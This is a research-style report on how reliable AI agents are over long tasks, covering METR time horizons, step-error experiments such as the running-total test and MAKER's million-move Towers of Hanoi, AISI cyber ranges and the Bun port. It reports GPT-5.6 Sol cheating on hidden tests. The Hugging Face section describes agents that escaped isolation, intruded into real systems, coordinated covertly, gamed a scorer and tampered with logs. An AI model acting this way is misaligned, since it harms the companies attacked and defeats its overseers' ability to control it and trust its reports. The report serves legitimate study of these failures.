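| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | original tasks; 55% longer on the enlarged suite |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | enlarged suite |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours |
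| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | near the limit of the suite; 80% horizon about 4 hours |

METR (2026) reports that switching to the enlarged suite in January 2026 raised the estimated horizon of GPT-5 by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which would mean that an agent's half-life depends on both the agent and the set of tasks.

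The suite has few long tasks. The post *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models of the time, so one or two extra successes could change a model's measured horizon considerably. It also argued that many of these tasks were kinds that AI companies train their models on, which would make the trend a poor guide to other work.

By March 2026 the best models were solving most of the suite. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the suite has few very long tasks, and that the human times for these are more often guessed than measured. When an agent completes nearly every task, there is little evidence of the task length at which its success rate would fall to one half. That is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide. With a constant hazard, a horizon of 5.3 hours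 implies a 0.2% success rate on 48-hour tasks, and a horizon of 66 hours implies 60%. This range is far wider than the range from 6% to 20% that comes from the choice of curve.

Cotra had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. She doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, but by March she already thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

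METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks. The Decoder reported that the model's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. This lower bound does not show whether the trend has sped up or slowed down.

Cheating caused a different problem in June. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had evaluated with the same kind of scaffold. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR can count such a run as a failure, leave it out, or accept the score, and that choice greatly affects the measured horizon. Undetected cheating inflates the horizon because it produces false passes.

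In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities on just five tasks, including a contest to speed up the training of a small language model.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the horizon measurements in November. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The human times for the longest new tasks are again estimates.

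Agents did much worse where success was a matter of judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Newsroom America reported that the models also fell short of people at rating philosophical arguments. These failures are hard to attribute to accumulated errors, because an agent can carry out every step of a bad design correctly.

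### Tasks from real research

AI companies have begun to publish success rates on their own employees' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%.

These numbers allow a rough check of the curves on different tasks. If tasks in the longer group take about twice as long as those in the shorter one, then under a constant hazard the longer group's success rate would be the square of the shorter group's. That would be 21% in October and 5% in March, but the actual rates were 35% and 13%. To match them, k would have to be between about 0.4 and 0.5, even lower than Hamilton's values for METR's tasks.

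The mix of tasks may again be responsible. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for running models. Researchers may also hand over a long task only when they expect the agent to manage it, which would raise the success rate on long tasks.

Agents succeed much less often on OpenAI's and Google's internal tasks than METR's horizons suggest. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI's tasks and 9 minutes for Google's. His figure for OpenAI already allows for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Projections based on METR's tasks would put these horizons 33 and 41 times higher. Some gap is expected, because METR times people who are new to a task, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to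 ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave the projections three or four times too high, which Naam attributes to real work being messier than tasks that a program can score.

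## From September 2025: Experiments on the reliability of a single step

METR's tasks differ in many ways besides length. An agent may fail more often on long tasks because it performs each step worse in a long job, or only because a long job has more hard steps. To separate these explanations, other researchers repeated one simple kind of step and varied the number of repetitions. Such tasks are much more artificial than METR's, but the experimenter can check whether each step is correct.

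Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had language models keep a running total. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of 100 five-letter words a number between −99 and 99, such as 46 for "alone" and −64 for "doubt". In each turn the model receives one or more of these words, looks up their values and adds them to the total. The model is given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge it needs (the dictionary), so it only has to carry out instructions.

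With one word per turn and no written reasoning, the five largest of the seven models in the main test got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although the task needs no extra knowledge. The models were nearly perfect when they only looked up words or only added two numbers, but they made more mistakes when they also had to keep track of a total.

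### What a small gain is worth

Sinha and colleagues first worked out what the simple formula implies about progress. If p is the chance of getting a step right and s the required success rate, solving p^H = s for the length H gives

H = ln s / ln p

For a success rate of one half, this is Miranda's half-life, about 0.69/(1 − p). Its slope is about 0.69/(1 − p)², so the same gain in accuracy adds far more steps when accuracy is already high. Raising p by 0.1 percentage points adds less than a tenth of a step at 90%, about 8 steps at 99%, and about 347 steps at 99.8%.

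Tests of single steps can therefore make progress look slower than it is. Suppose four successive models get 98%, 99%, 99.5% and 99.75% of steps right. A chart of their accuracy flattens out, but the length of task they can complete half the time doubles with each model, from 34 steps to 69, 138 and 277.

This is LeCun's formula read in the other direction, and the algebra is just as sound. The last gain is small in percentage points, but a developer has to remove half of the remaining errors to achieve it, which may not be easy. The calculation also assumes that p stays constant during a run, which it did not in the experiment.

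### A history of mistakes

The models got worse at individual turns as a run went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model correctly added the new value to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make later turns wrong. The decline could have come from the growing length of the text, or from self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to make more errors when its own earlier errors are in its context.

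To tell the two apart, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If the whole history is correct, any loss of accuracy since the first turn must come from length. Any further loss as the share of wrong answers rises must come from the errors themselves.

Both effects appeared. With a correct history, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, while three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect. But the large models also lost accuracy as the share of planted errors rose, so making a model bigger helped with length but not with self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation continues a pattern of wrong answers.

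This is better evidence of causation than the agent runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled, because the experimenters chose where to put the errors. Errors also clustered in those runs, but hard tasks might have explained part of the clustering.

Self-conditioning begins only after an error, though, so it cannot explain why Qwen3-32B usually made its first mistake within 15 turns. Self-conditioning matters most for tasks where an agent has to recover from mistakes.

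Sinha and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling models to recheck the total at every turn helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks used so many tokens that the models ran out of context sooner. Qwen3 models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the check itself. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better, because old errors were no longer in its context. This suits a running total, where the model needs only the latest total, but an agent that loses its early turns may also lose its instructions.

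### Longer procedures

Eight months earlier, Ye, Yin and colleagues (2025) had tested 23 models in *LongProc* on six procedures that required answers of up to about 500, 2,000 or 8,000 tokens. In one procedure, the model receives a list of cities, each with exactly one onward connection, and has to write out the route from one city to another. This is a good check on the formula because a single wrong entry makes the whole answer wrong.

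The correct answers averaged 500, 2,000 and 5,800 tokens at the three levels. If the error rate per token were constant, going from 500 to 2,000 tokens would raise the success rate to the fourth power, and going from 2,000 to 5,800 would raise it to the power 2.9. The table compares these predictions, each calculated from the model's actual score at the level below, with the results.

| Model | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens, predicted | 2,000 tokens, actual | 5,800 tokens, predicted | 5,800 tokens, actual |
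|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97% | 89% | 96% | 89% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 92% | 77% | 47% | 34% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 95% | 81% | 90% | 74% | 31% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 97% | 89% | 61% | 24% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70% | 24% | 1% | about 0 | 0% |

Accuracy usually fell faster than it would with a constant error rate, especially on the longest routes. Each score comes from 100 problems, so some of the smaller gaps could be chance. The list of cities also grew with the route, from about 1,200 tokens to 12,000, which probably made each lookup harder.

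Another test by Ye and colleagues rules out earlier errors as an explanation. They divided the longest answers into quarters and gave the model the correct text of all preceding quarters before it wrote the next. Models still did worse in the later quarters. The hazard therefore rose within a single repetitive task, whereas in METR's data it fell across tasks of different lengths. The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast is consistent with the suspicion that METR's falling hazard partly reflects a mix of easy and hard tasks.

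### Reasoning before answering

Self-conditioning disappeared in the Qwen3 models that reason before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. One is that these models were trained partly with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results instead of likely continuations. The other is that the conversation history leaves out the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may approach each turn afresh. The experiment does not separate the two. Written reasoning is not enough by itself, since Gemma3 models that reasoned only because they were prompted to still did worse after a history of errors.

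Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues increased the number of words per turn to find the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six words. The table's last column shows the error rate that would produce these results if it were the same at every step.

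| Model, with reasoning | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 steps | 0.01% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 steps | 0.05% |
| Grok 4 | 384 steps | 0.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 steps | 0.19% |

At GPT-5's implied rate, an agent would complete Hassabis's 5,000 steps without a mistake about 60% of the time if each step were as easy as looking up and adding a number.

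Adding a list of numbers is not strictly a chain of steps, because a model could in principle add many of them in parallel. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test by having models multiply 2×2 matrices, a task that computer scientists generally believe cannot be shortened in the same way. No model could reliably multiply even two matrices without reasoning, but the models managed much longer chains with it.

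### Similar failures in agents

To see whether self-conditioning also affects agents, Sinha and colleagues reviewed a published collection of failed agent runs in which other researchers had described what went wrong. They looked for agents that repeated an earlier mistake until the run failed. By their count, this happened in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text world). In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

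They warn that the correctness of a step in such a task is often a matter of judgment. The count is also a flawed measure of self-conditioning. An agent may repeat a failing search because the earlier failures are in its context, or because it has no better idea. To find out which, someone would have to edit the history of real agent runs, as Sinha and colleagues did with the running total.

### A million moves

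If long histories and old errors harm a model's performance, a scaffold can withhold the history. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) did this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out the whole solution did well with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

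MAKER, the system that Meyerson and colleagues built, calls a model separately for every move. Each prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a method for finding the next move. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The model returns its move and the resulting position, and the scaffold passes both to the next call.

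An error is still possible at each of the million moves, so the scaffold collects several answers for every move and accepts the first to lead every other answer by k votes.

The accuracy of the vote follows from a short argument. Suppose there are only two candidate answers, and each vote is independent and right with probability p. In any sequence of votes that the right answer wins, it has k more votes than the wrong one. Swapping every vote produces a sequence that the wrong answer wins by k. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. Since this ratio is the same for every such pair, it is also the ratio between the two answers' overall chances of winning, and therefore

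P(vote is right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The chance of getting the whole puzzle right is this probability raised to the power of the number of moves. For 20 disks, the formula gives these results:

| Accuracy of a single answer (p) | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 0 | about 0 | 34% | 99% |
| 99.9% | about 0 | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

Even a model that gets 90% of moves right would complete the puzzle 98% of the time with k = 8. Success still decays exponentially with the number of moves, but at p = 99%, raising k by one allows about 99 times as many moves for the same chance of success. The required k therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

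Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning. They chose k = 3, the smallest lead for which the formula gave at least a 95% chance of success. Reaching 95% with that lead requires an error rate below about 0.36% according to the formula, and the rate for short answers in their data was around 0.1%. MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

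With at least three answers per move, the run took more than 3.1 million calls. The shortest answers in the first round were 256 tokens long, so the model must have written at least about 800 million tokens. A stronger model would have made fewer mistakes, but Meyerson and colleagues estimate that the other commercial models they considered would have cost thousands of dollars more. Cognizant (2025), the company whose laboratory ran the experiment, reports that small models gave the most reliability per dollar.

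The method depends on splitting the task into very small steps. If each call covered 1,000 moves at p = 99%, the cost for the same k would be about 23,000 times higher, because a vote would count for the right answer only if all 1,000 moves were correct.

### Errors that votes share

The formula for the vote assumes that separate calls make independent errors. To make errors more independent, MAKER discards any answer that exceeds 750 tokens or has the wrong format, and samples another. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. They were too rare to change the average error rate much, but they did affect how often errors coincided. With independent errors, the first two votes should both have been wrong on no more than one or two moves in the whole puzzle. When Meyerson and colleagues kept long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, both votes were wrong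 on many more moves. Discarding these answers removed some of the coincidences.

One move, number 10,241, took 18 rounds of voting before the right answer won. In the wrong answers shown in the paper, the model misread which end of a list was the top of a stack and made an illegal move. Two of these answers chose the same illegal move but recorded the disk at opposite ends of the list, so the scaffold counted them as different candidates.

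Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 sampled moves, and it got no move wrong both times. This is weak evidence that its errors are independent. At an error rate of 0.1%, each test would produce only about ten errors, so a substantial tendency to fail on the same moves could easily go unnoticed.

### What the puzzle leaves out

The prompt told the model how to find each move, and every move had exactly one right answer. The experiment therefore shows that a scaffold can make the execution of a known method extremely reliable. It does not test whether an agent can find the method, notice that a plan no longer fits the situation, or handle an unexpected result. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution from "insights" and acknowledge that a program could solve the puzzle.

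Voting is also much harder when correct answers can differ. Two programmers can correctly fix the same bug with different code. The scaffold would then need another model to decide which answers are equivalent, and that model could also make mistakes. If every call follows the same bad plan, voting on each step will reduce errors in carrying out the plan but won't correct the plan itself.

In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini split up multiplication problems itself and put the splits to a vote as well. With enough votes, it got all the five-digit by five-digit problems right and about 95% of the six-digit ones. So MAKER's approach does not always need someone to supply the steps, although each of these problems still has one right answer.

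Sinha and colleagues found that voting only marginally improved Gemma3 12B's results on the running total when they gave it as many tokens for parallel answers as it would have used for reasoning. This is consistent with the puzzle result, because voting helps only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. Without reasoning, the models in the running-total test could not reliably add even two values in one turn.

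### Moves that a model keeps getting wrong

A follow-up, *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), found the same problem in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle almost as tidy as the Towers of Hanoi. Two blocks of n pieces have to swap places along a line by sliding and jumping, and the solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. *LEAD* tested several models. As before, the prompt explained the method and each call covered one move.

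On the Towers of Hanoi, error rates were low throughout, which is consistent with Meyerson's result. On Checkers Jumping, the models got most moves right almost every time but got a few wrong more than half the time. Taking more votes makes an error on such a move more likely. If the right answer gets 40% of the votes and a single wrong answer gets the rest, the right answer wins 23% of the time at k = 3 and 1.7% at k = 10.

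The average error rate doesn't show this difference. Suppose a 168-move puzzle has three moves that a model gets right 40% of the time, and the model never fails on the others. Its average error rate is about 1.1%. If every move had that error rate, voting with k = 3 would raise the chance of a perfect run from 16% to 99.98%. With the errors concentrated on three moves, voting lowers that chance from 6.4% to 1.2%.

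Success also did not fall steadily with length. These are the shares of puzzles that GPT-5.2 solved:

| Pieces per side | Moves | One answer per move | Voting, k = 3 | Looking ahead (LEAD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

No formula based only on length could produce the fourth column. A puzzle with 16 pieces per side is longer than one with 15, but it apparently contains no move that GPT-5.2 consistently gets wrong.

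LEAD, the method in the last column, gives the model a little context back. The scaffold first asks for several answers and accepts the move if they all agree. If they disagree, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting from the current position and from the one before it. The scaffold rejects continuations that conflict with moves already made and chooses the current move by a vote among the rest. A position that is hard for the model as a starting point can be easy when the model reaches it from the previous one. LEAD still accepts a wrong move if all the first answers make the same mistake.

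The hard moves differed between models, so combining models could help more than collecting extra votes from one model. The study of different monitors that Chen and colleagues cite also found this.

### Voting on less tidy work

Some proposals for business use still assume that the problem does not arise. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) explicitly assumes that repeated calls make independent errors, that each call is right more than half the time, and that failed calls do not systematically give the same wrong answer. At some moves in Checkers Jumping, GPT-5.2 was right half the time or less, which violates at least the second assumption.

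*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) analyzes majority voting when errors are not independent. If the model answers some hard cases wrong more often than not, then as the number of votes grows, the majority answer becomes almost certain to be wrong on those cases and right on the others. Adding votes therefore cannot bring the error rate below the share of hard cases.

The paper illustrates this with a bookkeeping entry that a model gets wrong 5.5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.12 between the errors of different answers. If the correlation comes from occasional failures that affect every answer at once, unlimited voting reduces the error rate to 0.7%. For other kinds of dependence, the remaining error could be as high as 3.1%. A ledger of 100 such entries would be entirely correct about 50% of the time at the lower error rate and 4% at the higher one, compared with almost always if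 errors were independent. The inputs are illustrative, but they show that even a weak correlation can remove most of the benefit of voting on a long job.

*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) describes an early test in such a setting, a pilot on cross-border sales tax that varies how much of each case a single agent handles. An agent has to classify the transaction, decide which country's rules apply, find the rate, check for exemptions and determine whether the buyer or the seller accounts for the tax. This is closer to office work than moving disks is. But the pilot uses a limited set of rules under which every case has one unambiguous answer, which makes votes easy to count, as it does with the disks.

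### When one right step helps the next

Dependence between steps can also make long runs more reliable than the formula predicts. Pushkin and Abbé found that when GPT-5.2 got the first of eight moves right, it usually stayed accurate for the rest. On the harder puzzles, it did better when each call could include any number of moves than when each call was limited to one. A scaffold that removes the history protects the model from its old mistakes, but it also removes correct work that could have guided it.

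A numerical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model gets the first of eight moves right 80% of the time. It then gets each later move right 99% of the time if the first was right, but only 20% of the time if the first was wrong. Its average accuracy on a later move is about 83%, and multiplying the averages for all eight moves predicts that it will get them all right 22% of the time. It actually does so 75% of the time, because most of the errors occur in runs that started badly. In those runs, the same dependence means the model will rarely recover without help.

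## 2026: Long runs by frontier agents

The puzzle experiments isolate one kind of step under controlled conditions. In 2026 frontier agents also worked for hours or days on messier tasks: attacking simulated company networks, translating a large program into another programming language and, without permission, breaking into a real company's systems. These runs are harder to interpret because they mix many kinds of step and nobody labels each one as right or wrong.

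### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines in four subnetworks. An agent starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database. The attack is a chain of 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how AISI scores an agent's progress by nine milestones.

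Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

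An agent that gets each step right with probability p and cannot repair a failure finishes all 32 steps with probability p^32. Finishing 3 runs in 10 implies p = 0.3^(1/32), or about 96.3%, and finishing 6 in 10 implies about 98.4%. The table adds later results from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, in which AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested a model from Moonshot AI. The last column shows how many steps an agent would complete on average if it had the implied reliability at every step.

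| Model | Runs finished | Average steps completed | Implied reliability per step | Average steps at that reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | – | – |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 | 93.1% | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 22 | 96.3% | 18 |
| Leading US models, July | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 | 98.4% and 98.9% | 25 and 27 |

The models tended to fail later than a constant risk per step would predict. Mythos Preview's seven unfinished runs in April ended after about 18 steps on average, compared with the 12 expected if each step had a 96.3% chance of success. The later steps may be harder, or the agent may have run out of tokens.

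Ten runs are also too few for a precise figure. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, or 91.9% to 98.7% per step. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed two runs in ten, and AISI soon afterwards reported three.

Even an exact figure would only summarise the run, because it leaves out the retries within a step. An agent completes a step even if it fails at first and then succeeds by trying something else. Suppose that attempts are independent, that each works 28% of the time, and that the agent can make up to ten attempts at each step. It would then complete 96.3% of steps. Raising the success rate of a single attempt to 34% would account for the improvement to 98.4%. With up to 20 attempts per step, the original agent would finish 96% of its runs.

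The number of attempts depends on the budget, which in these tests was 100 million tokens per run. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress as it neared this limit. A run makes no more progress after a mistake the model can't recover from, so at least some of the unfinished runs could probably still have succeeded. The 3.7% error rate per step implied by the April result therefore overstates how often the model made such mistakes.

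AISI saw a similar effect of the token budget on separate, narrower tasks. Six of them would take an expert at least eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and it also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. AISI says its tasks are too short to show how sharply reliability would fall on longer ones.

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, such a record does not show whether a model lacked the skill for one particular step or could not sustain a long plan. If GLM-5.2 lacked the skill, the problem resembles the few moves that GPT-5.2 kept getting wrong in Checkers Jumping. GLM-5.2's average reliability on this network would then be a poor guide to its reliability on another network of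 the same length, which might not contain such a step.

An agent in this test can check much of its progress as it goes, because the network's responses usually show whether an action has worked. Failed actions also have few consequences, because the network has no defenders and AISI does not penalise actions that would set off an alarm. Government bodies ran the tests, so the results don't depend on the developers' own claims, but AISI had deliberately built a route to the goal into the network.

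### A harder network

AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger security, without the planted route. In December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which lost a twelfth run to an infrastructure fault.

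Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports median run times of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. A model with a true success rate below 76% would succeed 11 times in a row less than 5% of the time. Over 42.6 hours, a 76% success rate corresponds to an unrecoverable error rate of about 0.6% per hour, so GPT-6 Astra's error rate on this task was probably lower.

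The agents almost certainly made many mistakes they could recover from. AISI describes them testing hypotheses with experiments and building or repairing their own tools. The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that the older model lacked some ability the task required, although over runs this long, a large drop in the error rate could also turn consistent failure into consistent success.

AISI tested the models with their safeguards disabled, and a configuration mistake gave them more initial access than intended. The network's machines had automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, whose staff helped review the network's design, cautioned that the result does not prove that a model could evade a capable security team. Such a team could shut the agent out after a failed attempt, making an otherwise recoverable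 error permanent.

### Translating half a million lines of code

Bun is a set of tools for running, testing and packaging JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines. The port took one engineer 11 days, using about 50 workflows, which are scripts that distribute work among many agents. At one stage, 64 copies of Claude worked at the same time.

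According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents wrote a first version of the whole translation in about two days. During this stage they were not allowed to use slow commands, including Rust's build tool, so they could not check whether the code would compile into a working program. Instead, every change went through two adversarial reviews, in which the reviewer's job was to find faults.

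The result did not compile, and Claude then fixed about 1,600 compiler errors in about 12 hours, or one error for every 335 lines of the original. Two earlier reviews of the code had missed all of these errors, though they may have removed many others. The number of actual mistakes may have been smaller than 1,600, because one mistake can cause several compiler errors.

A program can compile and still do the wrong thing, so Sumner relied on a test suite with about a million assertions, each checking one detail of the program's behaviour. The tests do not depend on the language Bun is written in, so he could run the old version's tests on the new one. Willison (2026) quotes Sumner as saying that he at first did not expect the port to work, but changed his mind a few days in, when a high share of the tests began to pass.

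Sumner also checked the agents' output himself, reading it for most of the 11 days. When he found a problem, he had Claude change the procedure as well as the code. A corrected procedure can prevent the same error in thousands of later lines. In the feedback formula, this lowers e rather than only raising the share of errors that get repaired.

With an error every few hundred lines, the chance of a flawless first version was effectively zero. That hardly mattered, because the compiler and the tests revealed most errors and the agents could edit any line again. The agents also had a working program to copy, so they were following a known design rather than inventing one. In this respect, the port resembles the million-move puzzle more than its size suggests.

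Outside evidence suggests that the new version works in practice. Willison searched the installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found the names of 563 Rust source files. He concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices. Everyday use on that scale would probably expose serious faults, but it does not replace an independent audit of the code. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025, and Sumner, who works there, used a Claude model the company had not yet released.

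### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills. The agents got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

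Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe a several-day hack that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on the board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 took part in the attack.

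According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then worked for days to get the scoring program to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. The investigators concluded that the agents carried out the attack to find out how the scoring program worked.

The simple formula assumes that one agent has to complete every step alone. Suppose a plan has ten steps and an agent has a one in ten chance of completing each. A single agent has a one in ten billion chance of completing the plan. With 1,200 agents working separately, the chance that any of them completes it is still only about one in eight million. But if agents share the result of each completed step, the others can continue from there. With sharing, a group completes the plan about 95% of the time even if only 50 agents attempt each step.

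These numbers are illustrative and assume that attempts are independent, that the agents can recognise a success, and that one agent's failure does not spoil the step for the others. But they show why the reliability of a single agent can be a poor guide to what a communicating group can do. The message board worked somewhat like a shared checkpoint, since other agents could still use the discoveries of one that got stuck or ran out of time.

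Sharing also makes errors less independent. If one agent posts a false conclusion and hundreds of others rely on it, they will all make the same mistake. MAKER, the system that solved the million-move puzzle, avoided this by collecting each vote in a separate call. A vote among 1,200 agents would be much less informative if they had all read the same messages. Communication therefore helps a group when one success is enough, but weakens any safeguard that depends on agents disagreeing.

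An agent can usually tell whether it has gained access to a system, so the agents could check some of their progress during the intrusion. They had more difficulty learning whether the scorer would accept their cheats. People also had trouble checking the records, because noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. An overseer who counts errors from an agent's own log could miss the most important ones.

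Outsiders confirmed that the intrusion happened. Fortune (2026) reported on Hugging Face's own technical post-mortem. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote it, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious as it mapped out what it could do. METR took no payment for its investigation, and Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what their report notes. But OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, Fortune reported.

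The incident shows that agents can sustain a joint effort for days in a real setting, but not how often such efforts succeed. An attempt that failed on the first day would have attracted much less attention, and nobody has published a count of such attempts. The agents also ran under reduced safeguards, an unusually favourable condition. OpenAI maintains that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. If so, the run lasted as long as it did partly because nothing interrupted it.

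### Successes that needed help

Agents working alone look less impressive in OpenAI's records of its own research work. The company used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes of its researchers' requests to coding agents, and grouped the requests by how long a person would need to complete them. In the six months before its September report, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI found that agents still needed significant steering, especially on complex tasks.

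A success rate that includes tasks where a person helped can greatly overstate what an agent does unaided. If an agent completes 30% of tasks, half with help, and every intervention prevented a failure, it would complete only 15% alone. The unaided rate could be higher, because a researcher may also step in to add a request or save time. To find out how many runs would have failed without help, OpenAI would have to leave a random sample of agents alone and compare the results.

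The intervention figure is still compatible with OpenAI's announcement that it had built an "automated research intern". The company defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. If a person corrects an agent partway through a long task, the agent can finish despite a mistake of its own that would otherwise have ruined the run. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' output, and people still set the research priorities.

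OpenAI could establish the outcome of these tasks, so success could be checked at least at the end. The classifier was OpenAI's own, and no outside organisation has confirmed its judgments.

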